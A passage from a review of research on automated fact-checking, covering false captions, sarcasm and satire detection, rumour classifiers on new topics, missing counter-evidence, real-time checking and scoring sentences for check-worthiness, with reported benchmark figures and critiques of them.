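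A system can check for a false caption by looking for an earlier copy of the photograph with its original caption and testing whether both captions can be true of the same picture. Frade and colleagues built a dataset of 11,088 caption pairs in 64 languages for this purpose. In the test set, they balanced contradictory and compatible pairs at each level of cosine similarity as far as possible, so a system can tell very little from similarity alone about whether two captions contradict each other.

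Entailment models adapted to the task reached F1 scores of only 0.66 and 0.72 on English translations of the captions. The language model Mistral 7B scored 0.73 without training on the task and 0.91 with it. But this improvement may partly come from style, because each contradictory pair includes the title of a fact-checking article, while each compatible pair consists of two claims. Frade and colleagues removed titles that openly denied a claim, but a trained model could still learn to recognise how fact-checkers write titles. On COSMOS, an older collection of image captions, the same training raised Mistral's F1 only from 0.83 to 0.85.

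Without the original caption, a system can only compare the new caption with the picture. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) examines this comparison by adding one right or wrong detail to a correct description of an image. The two versions share most of their words, so a model has to check the added detail to tell them apart. In the shipwreck photograph, the wrong details are the date and the place, which a picture of a boat at sea may not show.

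## Sarcasm and satire

Sarcasm conveys the opposite of its literal meaning, as when a stranded passenger praises the railway's "great service". Satire is invented or exaggerated reporting that the author expects readers to recognise as such. Both leave out context only because the author assumes that readers already have it.

Sarcasm reverses sentiment and stance, so criticism looks like praise and a denial looks like agreement. Satirists make claims that are literally false but don't offer them as fact. The text most similar to a rumour may be the satirical article that started it, as with the food stamp claim, and an entailment model will correctly find that the article supports the rumour.

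### A sarcastic reply in two classifiers

Suppose someone posts "The vaccine causes infertility" and another user replies "Great point, my three kids must be imaginary." The reply disputes the claim. VADER, the word list with rules for negation and emphasis, finds only one listed word, "great", with a value of 3.1:

score = 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15) = 0.62

The reply therefore counts as clearly positive. Writing "GREAT" in capitals and ending with three exclamation marks would make the sarcasm more obvious to most readers but raise the score to 0.77.

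A stance classifier that relies on single words makes a similar mistake. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Reply | Agrees | Disagrees | Discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great point, my three kids must be imaginary" | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "That is wrong, I have had three kids since my vaccination" | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

A system that counts the stances of replies would record the first user as supporting the claim. Detecting the sarcasm and reversing the label would correct this. Negating the whole sentence would not, because the user does have three children, and that is the evidence against the claim.

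Other sarcastic replies contain no praise to reverse. *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context* includes a forum post claiming that nobody has ever shown the Bible to be false, and the reply "Except for, ya know, like the whole Old Testament". Annotators in that 2018 study marked which sentences of the earlier post provoked the sarcasm. A fact-checking system needs the same information, because a post can make several claims and a reply may dispute only one of them.

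### How well software recognises sarcasm

Researchers used to collect sarcastic tweets by searching for the hashtag #sarcasm or by asking annotators to label tweets. Both methods produce errors, since a tweet with the hashtag may only be about sarcasm, and annotators can misjudge what a stranger meant. For the iSarcasmEval competition, described in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022) instead asked English-speaking Twitter users to supply one sarcastic and three ordinary tweets of their own and to rewrite the sarcastic one literally. One user rewrote "Gotta love people who follow you and unfollow" as a sentence beginning "I dislike people who follow me".

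The English test had 1,400 texts, of which 200 were sarcastic. The table shows F1 for the sarcastic class.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Winning team, three large text models combined | 0.605 |
| Second team | 0.569 |
| Organisers' BERT classifier | 0.348 |
| Organisers' classifier using TF-IDF | 0.275 |
| Labelling every text sarcastic | 0.250 |

The last figure follows from a precision of 200/1,400 and a recall of 1, so counting words was hardly better than no analysis. Part of the difficulty was that the training tweets were old posts, while the organisers had people write the sarcastic test examples.

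According to *RAM-SD* (2026), large language models have since become the best method for detecting sarcasm, although their results depend on the prompt and they miss cultural nuances. *Sarc7* (2025) describes their performance as generally poor. Both can be true, because the best available method can still make many mistakes.

*Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) reports a small test of an early version of ChatGPT, which recognised 28 of 50 sarcastic headlines and 43 of 50 ordinary ones. It missed the sarcasm in "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky", whose joke is that the discovery is obvious. A fact-checker would have trouble with this headline too, because Mars is rocky and only NASA's doubt is invented.

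Such tests usually mix satirical headlines from The Onion, an American humour site, with genuine news headlines from HuffPost. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) calls this benchmark style-specific and limited in scope. A classifier trained on it could score well just by telling the two publishers apart, as with the GossipCop stories.

### The effect of sarcasm on fact-checking

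Few studies measure how much sarcasm harms fact-checking. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) lists sarcasm among the known difficulties in finding claims worth checking but gives no figures. Abu Farha and colleagues cite an earlier competition in which sentiment classifiers did significantly worse on sarcastic tweets than on others, which is only indirect evidence about fact-checking.

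The nearest experiment, in *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024), tested searches for answers to general questions. Researchers added about a million sarcastic passages to a collection, making up 4.5% of the total. The share of correct passages that the retrievers found fell by 3% to 6%. A sarcastic passage came first in 9.7% to 16.2% of searches, two to four times the rate expected from the share of such passages in the collection. It was rarely a sarcastic version of the correct passage, so the retrievers were not simply confusing two versions of one text. Sarcastic passages that also distorted the facts harmed the answers more when the language model received them before the correct passage than after it.

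These results suggest that sarcasm could affect a search for evidence, but the size of the effect may differ in real fact-checking. Many of the passages were rewritten versions of ordinary text, and the retrievers may have favoured some feature of the rewriting other than sarcasm. The experiment also didn't test verdicts on claims.

### Separating satire from genuine and false news

Software can distinguish satire from genuine news fairly easily. *Fake or Real?* (2020) cites an earlier system that reached 94.3% accuracy from word counts alone. Other systems, such as the one in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017), add features such as parts of speech, readability and the number of capitals and digits. Potthast and colleagues' style study also had much more success with satire than with fake news.

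Telling satire from deceptive news is harder. Levi, Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire*, used 283 fake and 203 satirical stories, mostly about American politics. The collection's creators had labelled each story by its content rather than its publisher and found a reliable article to rebut each fake one. The test is more demanding than most because the stories share a topic and come from varied sources.

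A classifier that used only word counts reached an F1 of 0.67, and BERT reached 0.78 with the headline and full text. Levi and colleagues also tried measures of how well sentences connect, on the theory that satire makes absurd jumps. They report an F1 of 0.74, a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.66 for this method. These figures are inconsistent, because F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which is 0.69 here. The method's advantage over word counts was probably small.

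BERT's F1 was 0.61 when it was given only the headline. The published precision and recall are possible only if this score is for the satire class, and labelling every story satire would score 0.59. Headlines alone therefore barely helped the classifier, although they are often all that people share.

### The LUN dataset

Much research on satire uses Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), a dataset from 2017. In *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues gathered articles from seven unreliable sites and sorted the sites into satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Satire signals to readers that they shouldn't take it seriously, hoaxes are meant to convince them of an alarming story, and propaganda promotes a political or social agenda. The Onion supplied 14,170 of the 14,985 satirical articles. The researchers added 13,995 articles from trusted news organisations for comparison.

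A classifier used TF-IDF weights for words and short phrases to tell the four groups apart. It reached an F1 of 0.91 on new articles from the sites in its training data but only 0.65 on articles from other sites, where guessing would score 0.26. Words such as "reportedly" and "confirmed" pointed to satire, and phrases such as "on monday" pointed to trusted news. The drop on unfamiliar sites suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise publishers.

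Later researchers often merge the three unreliable types into one "fake" class. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023), which introduced the SheepDog detector, uses equal numbers of each, so a third of its fake articles are satire. SheepDog was 93.05% accurate on a test set of 1,500 articles, about 250 of them satirical, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on deceptive articles alone.

*A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection* (2021) instead counts LUN's satire as non-deceptive. The table shows how much this choice could change SheepDog's score if its answers stayed the same. It covers the two extreme cases that fit the published accuracy, which corresponds to about 1,396 correct answers.

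| How SheepDog treated satire | Satire counted as fake | Satire left out | Satire counted as non-deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called all 250 articles fake | 93.1% | 91.7% | 76.4% |
| Made all its 104 errors on satire | 93.1% | 100% | 90.3% |

A detector trained with the other labels could do better than the last column suggests. But a platform that used this detector to remove hoaxes and keep satire could get results far below 93%.

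It is also unclear whether SheepDog's training and test articles came from the same publishers. The paper describes a random split, which would put the same publishers in both sets, but later attributes the results to the absence of any overlap. In the original experiment, F1 differed by 26 points between these two kinds of split.

Tahmasebi and colleagues still use LUN with the merged class. So do Guo, He and colleagues (2026), who report 93.96% accuracy in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express emotions such as anger, and kept each article's original label. An angry rewrite could remove the humour from a satirical article and leave an ordinary false story, but with merged labels the accuracy score can't reflect that change.

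Some "fake news" scores on LUN come from models whose only fake training examples were satire. *Detecting fake news by enhanced text representation with multi-EDU-structure awareness* (2022) reports 95.9% accuracy on LUN, but all the fake articles in its training data came from The Onion. The same model design, trained on a different collection, reached 75% on BuzzFeed articles and 72% on PolitiFact articles. Those test sets had only about 200 articles each, and the change of training data may explain part of the gap. Even so, the 95.9% is weak evidence that the model can detect articles written to deceive.

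### Language models that repeat satire

In *Phare*, a set of safety tests, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models 876 questions based on satirical material. The questions were in English, French and Spanish, and the sources included The Onion and its French counterpart Le Gorafi. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. An example of a wrong answer named Italy, described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders and credited the story to the newspaper *Le Monde*.

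The answer repeated a joke as fact and attributed it to a respectable source. It isn't clear whether the model had memorised the satire or made up details to fit the question, which was worded as if the plan were real. Either way, a user who trusted the attribution would have no reason to suspect a joke.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that instructions to answer briefly made models up to 20% worse at resisting such questions. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models. This is probably because explaining that the story is satire takes more words than naming a country. The tests covered only models that don't reason before answering, so newer ones may behave differently.

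In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) tested current models on articles from The Onion and the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. The models had to name the real event, person or phenomenon behind each joke and could search the web. With a basic prompt, four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 out of 5 on the Australian articles. They often restated the invented characters and events as if they were real. On 100 of the same articles, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.5.

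Another language model graded the answers without any reference material. It was stricter than three human graders, giving a sample of 50 answers an average of 2.0 compared with their 2.7, but its scores correlated reasonably well with theirs (0.68). The large gap between small and leading models is therefore probably real. The gap matters to newsrooms that run small models to save money. The test doesn't show how often the leading models would recognise unlabelled satire.

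### Satire labels and lost sources

Social media platforms have sometimes flagged legitimate satire as misinformation. Levi and colleagues describe how Facebook responded with a separate "Satire" label for stories from known satire sites and stories that any sensible reader would recognise as a joke making a social point. Facebook reduced the reach of stories labelled false but not of those labelled satire. Some publishers of fake news therefore began to pose as satirists, with a small notice at the foot of each page, and their stories continued to spread as real news.

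The first test fails when a story loses its source. Someone who copies a headline or posts a screenshot usually leaves out the site's name and any satire notice, so readers have only the words to show that it is a joke. The claim that Republican senators had pledged to end the food stamp programme was not obviously a joke, and some of the people who shared it probably believed it. The original article can still be called satire even though PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, because the rating applies to the claim as it circulated rather than to the article as published.

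A system can preserve this distinction by storing the publisher with every text and tracing a claim to its earliest version. It then has to treat the attribution and the content as separate claims. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* gives the example "Mike said: the earth is flat", where Mike may have said this even though the content is false. Similarly, "a satirical site reported the pledge" is true but gives no reason to believe any senator signed one.

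## Claims on new topics and new events

A system that checks old claims well can fail on new ones for three reasons. Its classifier may have learned the vocabulary of past topics instead of features connected with truth. The new claim may use a language or style that was rare in the training data. Or nobody may have published reliable evidence about the claim yet. Unfamiliar vocabulary and style are forms of domain shift, a mismatch between the training data and the texts the system checks. Training on newer or more varied texts can reduce this mismatch, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

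### What random splits hide

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, training a classifier on most of the items and testing it on the rest. Most posts about a rumour appear within a short time, so a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) gives the example of ten similar tweets about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker. Six were in the training set and four in the test set, and the classifier labelled all four correctly, which it could do just by memorising the tweet.

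Mu and colleagues simulated the arrival of new rumours by training classifiers on the oldest 70% of the posts and testing them on the newest 20%. They split rumours and other posts separately so that both sets had the same proportion of rumours. The table shows BERT's macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for distinguishing rumours from other posts.

| Dataset | Posts used | Random split | Split by date |
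|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | about 740 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter 16 | about 410 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | about 5,800 | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | about 4,660 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On the two small Twitter datasets, BERT fell to about the level of guessing when the posts were split by date. Near-copies of training posts in the random splits explain little of this drop. One random split of Twitter 15 had 149 test posts, 35 of which differed from a training post by only two or three words. BERT classified all 35 correctly, but it also classified 102 of the other 114 (89%) correctly, compared with only 57% of the test posts in the split by date. Most of the advantage of a random split must therefore come from looser similarities, such as posts that name the same people or places.

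In a follow-up, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers that use the post along with comments and user profiles, which might seem less tied to a topic. One that follows the network of replies chose among four labels on Twitter 15. It was 83.8% accurate with a random split and 41.5% accurate on the newest posts, where guessing would give about 24%. The researchers also removed the source posts from the input and concluded that such classifiers depend too much on the post and neglect its context.

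The same study reports an apparently much better result on a collection of Chinese posts, where a classifier that reads the comments fell only from 95.5% to 94.6% when the posts were split by date. But the false rumours in that collection came from users whose posts Weibo had debunked, while the other posts came from mainstream news outlets. This difference in sources could explain the small drop, because a classifier that had only learned to recognise news style would keep working as the topics changed.

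For news articles, *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that scores drop sharply with unfamiliar publishers, as on LUN, but finds no clear link between scores and the number of months that had passed. Splitting the data by date can reveal reliance on old topics, but not reliance on publishers, which requires a split by publisher.

### Testing on another dataset

A stricter test is to train on one dataset and test on another. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports results for three models trained on ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news articles, and tested on LIAR, a collection of short PolitiFact statements. Within ISOT, the models separated fake articles from real ones almost perfectly, even on topics absent from the training data. On LIAR, they ranked false and true statements no better than chance, and all three were less accurate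 than labeling every statement real, which is right 56% of the time.

Moving from ISOT to LIAR changes the length, style and source of the texts as well as the topic, so the result doesn't show which change hurt performance most. It does show that a high score on one collection can be almost useless for predicting performance on another. Developers normally choose a model by its score on a small set held back from the training data, but the same audit found that this can mislead them. In the splits by topic, that score was highest where performance on the new topic was worst.

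Some systems transfer better. *E-CaTCH* (2025) reports 88% to 89% accuracy for a system that uses text and images, trained on one dataset and tested on another. The datasets have different shares of false posts, so these figures need to be compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a direction in a language model's internal numbers that separates false claims from true ones. A direction found with one collection of bare statements lost only 5% to 10% of its accuracy on another, but this is a relative loss, so it is impressive only if the original accuracy was high. Directions found with AVeriTeC, where the verdicts depend on evidence, were less reliable on other datasets.

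All these datasets also share a bias because journalists and researchers chose the claims. *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026) reports that ordinary users ask about a very different mix of claims.

### The August 2026 test on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues tested complete systems, including the search for evidence, on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. SciFact pairs biomedical claims written by experts with 5,183 research abstracts. ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with 394,269 abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. The systems included AIC CTU and Sanctuary, the winner and runner-up of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100, rounded to whole numbers.

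| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 23 | 33 | 33 | 22 |
| TF-IDF classifier, claim only | 37 | 40 | 59 | 37 |
| Longformer, claim only | 38 | 44 | 61 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43 | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with BM25 search | 43 | 45 | 32 | 35 |
| Sanctuary | 48 | 70 | 31 | 39 |
| AIC CTU | 37 | 48 | 29 | 34 |

Sanctuary scored 0.70 on the scientific claims and 0.31 on the climate posts, slightly worse than random labels. A classifier that uses only the words of the claim scored nearly twice as high on those posts. The comparison favors the classifier, because it was trained on other ClimateCheck claims, while Sanctuary was built for a different task. ClimateCheck also often words the same claim in several ways, so versions of one claim may have appeared in both the training and test data. The result is a reason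 for caution about ClimateCheck's labels as much as about Sanctuary.

Finding evidence was much harder for the climate posts. AIC CTU found 73% of the relevant SciFact abstracts within its first five results. On ClimateCheck, no system found more than 12% in the first five or 26% in the first twenty. One post, paraphrased here, was "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis". It shared no words with the relevant abstract, and the search returned an unrelated one about sea surface temperature.

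The average Jaccard overlap between claims and gold evidence was 0.122 on ClimateFEVER, 0.093 on AVeriTeC, 0.087 on SciFact and 0.047 on ClimateCheck. Vocabulary is probably not the only cause, because the ClimateCheck collection is 76 times as large as SciFact's. The topic alone is a less likely explanation, since Sanctuary did much better than chance on ClimateFEVER's climate claims.

Two further experiments changed only the evidence. The table shows how the accuracy of two Llama models changed, in percentage points.

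| Change | Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no evidence to search results | Llama 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| From no evidence to search results | Llama 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
| From search results to gold evidence | Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| From search results to gold evidence | Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

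Gold evidence helped everywhere, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The ClimateCheck results support this only in part. With the gain from gold evidence added, the two models would reach about 42% and 50% accuracy, below the 53% and 54% they reached with no evidence. These estimates are approximate because one experiment used BM25 and the other TF-IDF. Still, the models apparently had trouble connecting a joking post to a formal abstract, even when given the right one.

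An appendix repeats the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger commercial model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 climate posts. The table shows how many the model judged correctly.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, of 63 | ClimateCheck, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 38 |
| One TF-IDF search | 24 | 33 |
| Up to two rounds of search | 30 | 31 |
| Gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

Poor search results more than halved the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC, possibly because a stronger model follows instructions more closely and answers "not enough evidence" when it receives irrelevant pages, even if it would have given the right verdict without them. Letting the model request a second search helped on AVeriTeC but not on the climate posts. Compared with no evidence, gold evidence added only four correct verdicts in one sample and one in the other. The model may have seen many of these claims,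 or fact-checks of them, in its training data, so its 51 correct verdicts are weak evidence of how well it would judge new claims.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 40 cases that systems had got wrong and attributed 38% of them to mistaken or debatable labels. In one, a sarcastic post calling global warming "fake news" had been labelled as if it were sincere. The two reviewers agreed on 72% of the cases, which is a score of 0.55 after correcting for chance agreement. Usmanova and colleagues therefore disregard gaps below about five points. That limit is a rule of thumb, since the overall share of wrong labels can't be estimated from 40 errors, but Sanctuary's drop of nearly 39 points far exceeds it.

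### When nobody has published a refutation

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argues that new falsehoods are usually harder to refute than a claim such as "Telemundo broadcasts in English", which a reference work can refute by describing Telemundo as a Spanish-language network. The paper's main example is the claim that Covid-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not harm sharks until fact-checkers took up the claim.

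Fact-checkers answered one claim about vaccines by refuting its premise that the vaccines required a shark extract. This method works only if the checker knows why someone made the claim. In another case, people said that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts. The text of a tax law refuted their claim because they had relied on that law, and it contained no such provision. The same text would be weak evidence against someone who had another source.

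Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false or misleading claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. They excluded 25 that were unsuitable for a text-based system, for instance because they depended on an image. For the remaining 75, they recorded how the fact-checkers had refuted each claim.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the reasoning or source behind it | 35 | 47% |
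| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Showing that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| Statements by experts alone | 1 | 1% |

A system that looks for text contradicting the claim could at best handle the 20 claims in the second row. The sample is small and some claims fitted more than one row, but the argument holds unless that share is badly wrong. Better entailment models would not help with the other claims, because checking them requires knowing where they came from. A language model that can investigate a claim's origin has more options than the systems of 2022, but it must still show that the source it finds is the one people relied on.

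Older datasets made new claims look easier to check than they are, because their evidence often included a published fact-check of the claim. MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims, uses Google results as evidence. Glockner and colleagues searched the results for 16,244 false or misleading claims and found signs of a leaked verdict, meaning one already published by fact-checkers, for 69.7% of them. They then read the results for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32. Of the other 68, only five had any evidence against them. A BERT model trained on this evidence reached a macro-F1 of 59.7 out of 100 on PolitiFact claims with detected leaks and 25.6 on those without.

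Live search can find a denial or an official record within hours of its publication, and it can also find an existing fact-check of the claim. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, even when the researchers had not supplied any articles. No such article exists for a claim that nobody has checked. The researchers did not test breaking news and warn that performance there may be worse.

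The same caution applies to *ClaimCheck*, which reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC with live search and a model of only 4 billion parameters. The web may now hold far more about those claims than it did on the day they appeared. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) accepts only Google results from before the claim. That rule prevents leaks but is stricter than the conditions in a newsroom, where someone checking a six-hour-old claim can also use whatever others have published since it appeared.

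### Claims less than a day old

The most realistic test is to check new claims as they appear and compare the results with those of people checking them at the same time. Arya and colleagues did this with RealTiCheck, presented in November 2026. The system searches the web, has a language model assess the documents and then decides whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. On standard benchmarks, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 improved by 5.9% when the system used only mainstream news, by 14.7% when it used only documents relevant to the claim, and by 19.1% when it applied both filters.

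For the live test, seven professional fact-checkers spent six days judging 174 new claims using the evidence available at the time. RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" if the share of its evidence that supports it passes a set threshold. For example, a claim supported by two of five documents passes a threshold of 25% but not one of 75%. A simple majority vote often gave worse results than a threshold chosen for the task.

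At the 25% threshold, the system's F1 for "supported" was 0.83, measured against the fact-checkers' verdicts. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, it achieved 0.87, so some of its errors were probably on claims that divided the professionals too. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.81 on the benchmarks, because macro-F1 also counts the other class. A rule that called every claim supported would have an F1 of

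2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of claims that the fact-checkers judged supported. If p were 50%, the rule would score 0.67 and the system's 0.83 would be a clear improvement. If p were 71%, the rule would score 0.83 as well.

Newsrooms can adjust the threshold for different kinds of work. At 75%, precision for "supported" was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the claims the system marked as supported. Arya and colleagues suggest a setting like this for routine triage, when a newsroom wants few false positives, and one with higher recall for major events.

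RealTiCheck's two labels suit new claims in one respect, because a claim can be "not supported" even if nobody has published a refutation. But an invented story and a true one reported by only one witness could both be "not supported" on the first day, and the label wouldn't show readers this important difference.

### Language models on other languages and later events

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models without search on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict", and partly false claims counted as false. All five models are now old, but few tests cover so many languages.

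GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but that figure covers only the claims it judged. It gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so it was right on about 42% of the whole collection. GPT-3.5 was less accurate, at 69.4%, but gave a verdict far more often and was right on about 58% of the collection. Which model is better for a newsroom depends on whether it considers a wrong verdict worse than no verdict.

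All five models did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions.

| Model | Accuracy on factual claims | Accuracy on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

"Opinions" here are claims that fact-checkers had judged and that express a belief or an evaluation. To give an invented example, "This disastrous vaccine is making women infertile" would count as an opinion, while "The vaccine causes infertility" would not. GPT-3.5 separated the opinions from the other claims, and a manual check of 50 claims found two mistakes. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely on cues such as tone, formality and plausibility, and that plainly worded claims offer fewer of these cues.

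The models may also have done better on opinions because more of them were false, which would help a model that usually answers "false" regardless of wording. For GPT-3.5, the researchers ran a regression that controlled for each claim's verdict, language and age, and the odds of an error were still 2.7 times as high for factual claims as for opinions. They report no such check for the other four models.

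Accuracy also varied widely between languages. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of the claims in Serbian and 46% in Arabic, but only 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. Claim-matching systems performed almost as well in languages absent from their training. Part of the variation may arise because each language has its own fact-checking organisations, some of which may publish fact-checks of almost nothing but false claims.

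One way to adapt a model to an unfamiliar language is to continue its general training on ordinary text in that language before teaching it to detect false news. *Fake News Classification in Urdu* (2025) describes this method with two multilingual models and about a million Urdu news articles. It finds the approach promising but stresses that the choice of model matters. This extra training can teach a model the language, but it does not teach the model which current claims are true.

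Without search, a language model has no information about events after its training. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives the example of Myanmar's military government ending the state of emergency on 31 July 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data of six models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. In tests by Saju and colleagues, accuracy was unexpectedly higher on claims made after a model's training data ended than on earlier claims, at 79.8% versus 66.1% for GPT-3.5 and 80.5% versus 72.6% for GPT-4o.

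The researchers offer several explanations: a later claim can concern an earlier event, the companies may have updated the models after the official date, and the models may judge by style. Changes in which claims fact-checkers choose could be just as important. Glockner and colleagues found that PolitiFact's fact-checkers have increasingly selected false claims since 2016, and that fewer than 10% of the claims they checked in 2021 were true or mostly true. With the labels that Saju and colleagues used, a program that labeled every one of those 2021 claims false would have been more than 90% accurate without any information about that year's events.

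## Choosing claims for review and acting on the scores

A televised debate between presidential candidates has about 1,300 or 1,400 sentences, and fact-checkers examine only a few dozen of them. Software can help them choose by scoring each sentence. A newsroom can use the scores to decide what to read first. A platform could use them to label or remove posts, where a mistake does more harm.

### ClaimBuster

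ClaimBuster estimates the probability that a sentence contains a factual claim the public would want checked. A team in Texas began building it in December 2014, and Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*. They paid people to sort sentences from the presidential debates of 1960 to 2012 into three classes: not factual ("But I think it's time to talk about the future"), factual but unimportant ("Next Tuesday is Election day") and check-worthy ("He voted against the first Gulf War"). About 24% of the 20,617 sentences with an agreed label were check-worthy.

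The program turns each sentence into several kinds of features. The table shows them for a sentence about the budget surplus and the national debt when President Bush took office.

| Feature | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.85 |
| Length | 21 words |
| Words | a TF-IDF weight for each word |
| Parts of speech, 43 types | three past-tense verbs, two number words and others |
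| Named entities, 26 types | one person |

The sentiment score is close to the most negative possible, although the sentence is a calm statement about public finances. The word "debt" probably lowered the score, so it reflects the topic more than any emotion.

A classifier called a support vector machine then finds a boundary between check-worthy sentences and all others and converts each sentence's position relative to that boundary into a probability. Past-tense verbs and numbers were the most useful features. Numbers appeared in 45% of the check-worthy sentences and 6% of the non-factual ones.

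The usefulness of sentiment is less certain. In *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015) ranked it among the four most important features of an early version. But their ranking method tends to favour features with many possible values, such as a continuous score, and they did not test the classifier without sentiment.

Other researchers have given reasons for using sentiment to select claims. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) suggests that a highly negative sentence can signal an interesting claim. Lespagnol, Mothe and Ullah (2019), in *Information Nutritional Label and Word Embedding to Estimate Information Check-Worthiness*, assume that emotional sentences may be meant to deceive. They added scores for emotion, factuality, controversy and technical language to word embeddings, but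 did not test emotion separately. Mean average precision rose from 0.210 to 0.230 with their best learning method and fell slightly with two of the other four.

ClaimBuster reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.67 on check-worthy debate sentences, for an F1 of 0.70. About 94 of its 100 highest-scoring sentences were check-worthy. On a sample of 1,000 political tweets, only 19 of the top 100 were. Part of the drop is due to the sample, which contained only 39 check-worthy tweets, so even a perfect ranking could have put no more than 39 in the top 100. Someone who read the top 200 would have found 29 of them.

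Hassan and colleagues also compared the scores with journalists' choices in 21 primary debates before the 2016 election. Sentences that CNN checked had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the rest, and the result for PolitiFact was nearly the same. The one difference in topics was that social issues made up about 9% of the journalists' checks but only about 2% of the high-scoring sentences. A newsroom that read only the high-scoring sentences would therefore have missed many claims about social issues.

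### Current methods

Large language models have not clearly improved on ClaimBuster's score. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) gave models six examples and asked them to score sentences from the 2016 debates. They also tested a model that a fact-checking start-up already uses, which was fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled claims. The table shows F1 for the check-worthy class.

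| Model | F1 | F1 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The correction uses text similarity. For each new sentence, the program finds the ten closest sentences that people have already labelled and calculates

corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the ten sentences

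If a model gives high scores to sentences about mental health that annotators considered unimportant, the correction lowers the model's score for the next similar sentence. But with three neighbours instead of ten, the correction also lowered Gemma's score for "I have no loans from Russia" from 0.30 to −0.33, although annotators had labelled the sentence check-worthy.

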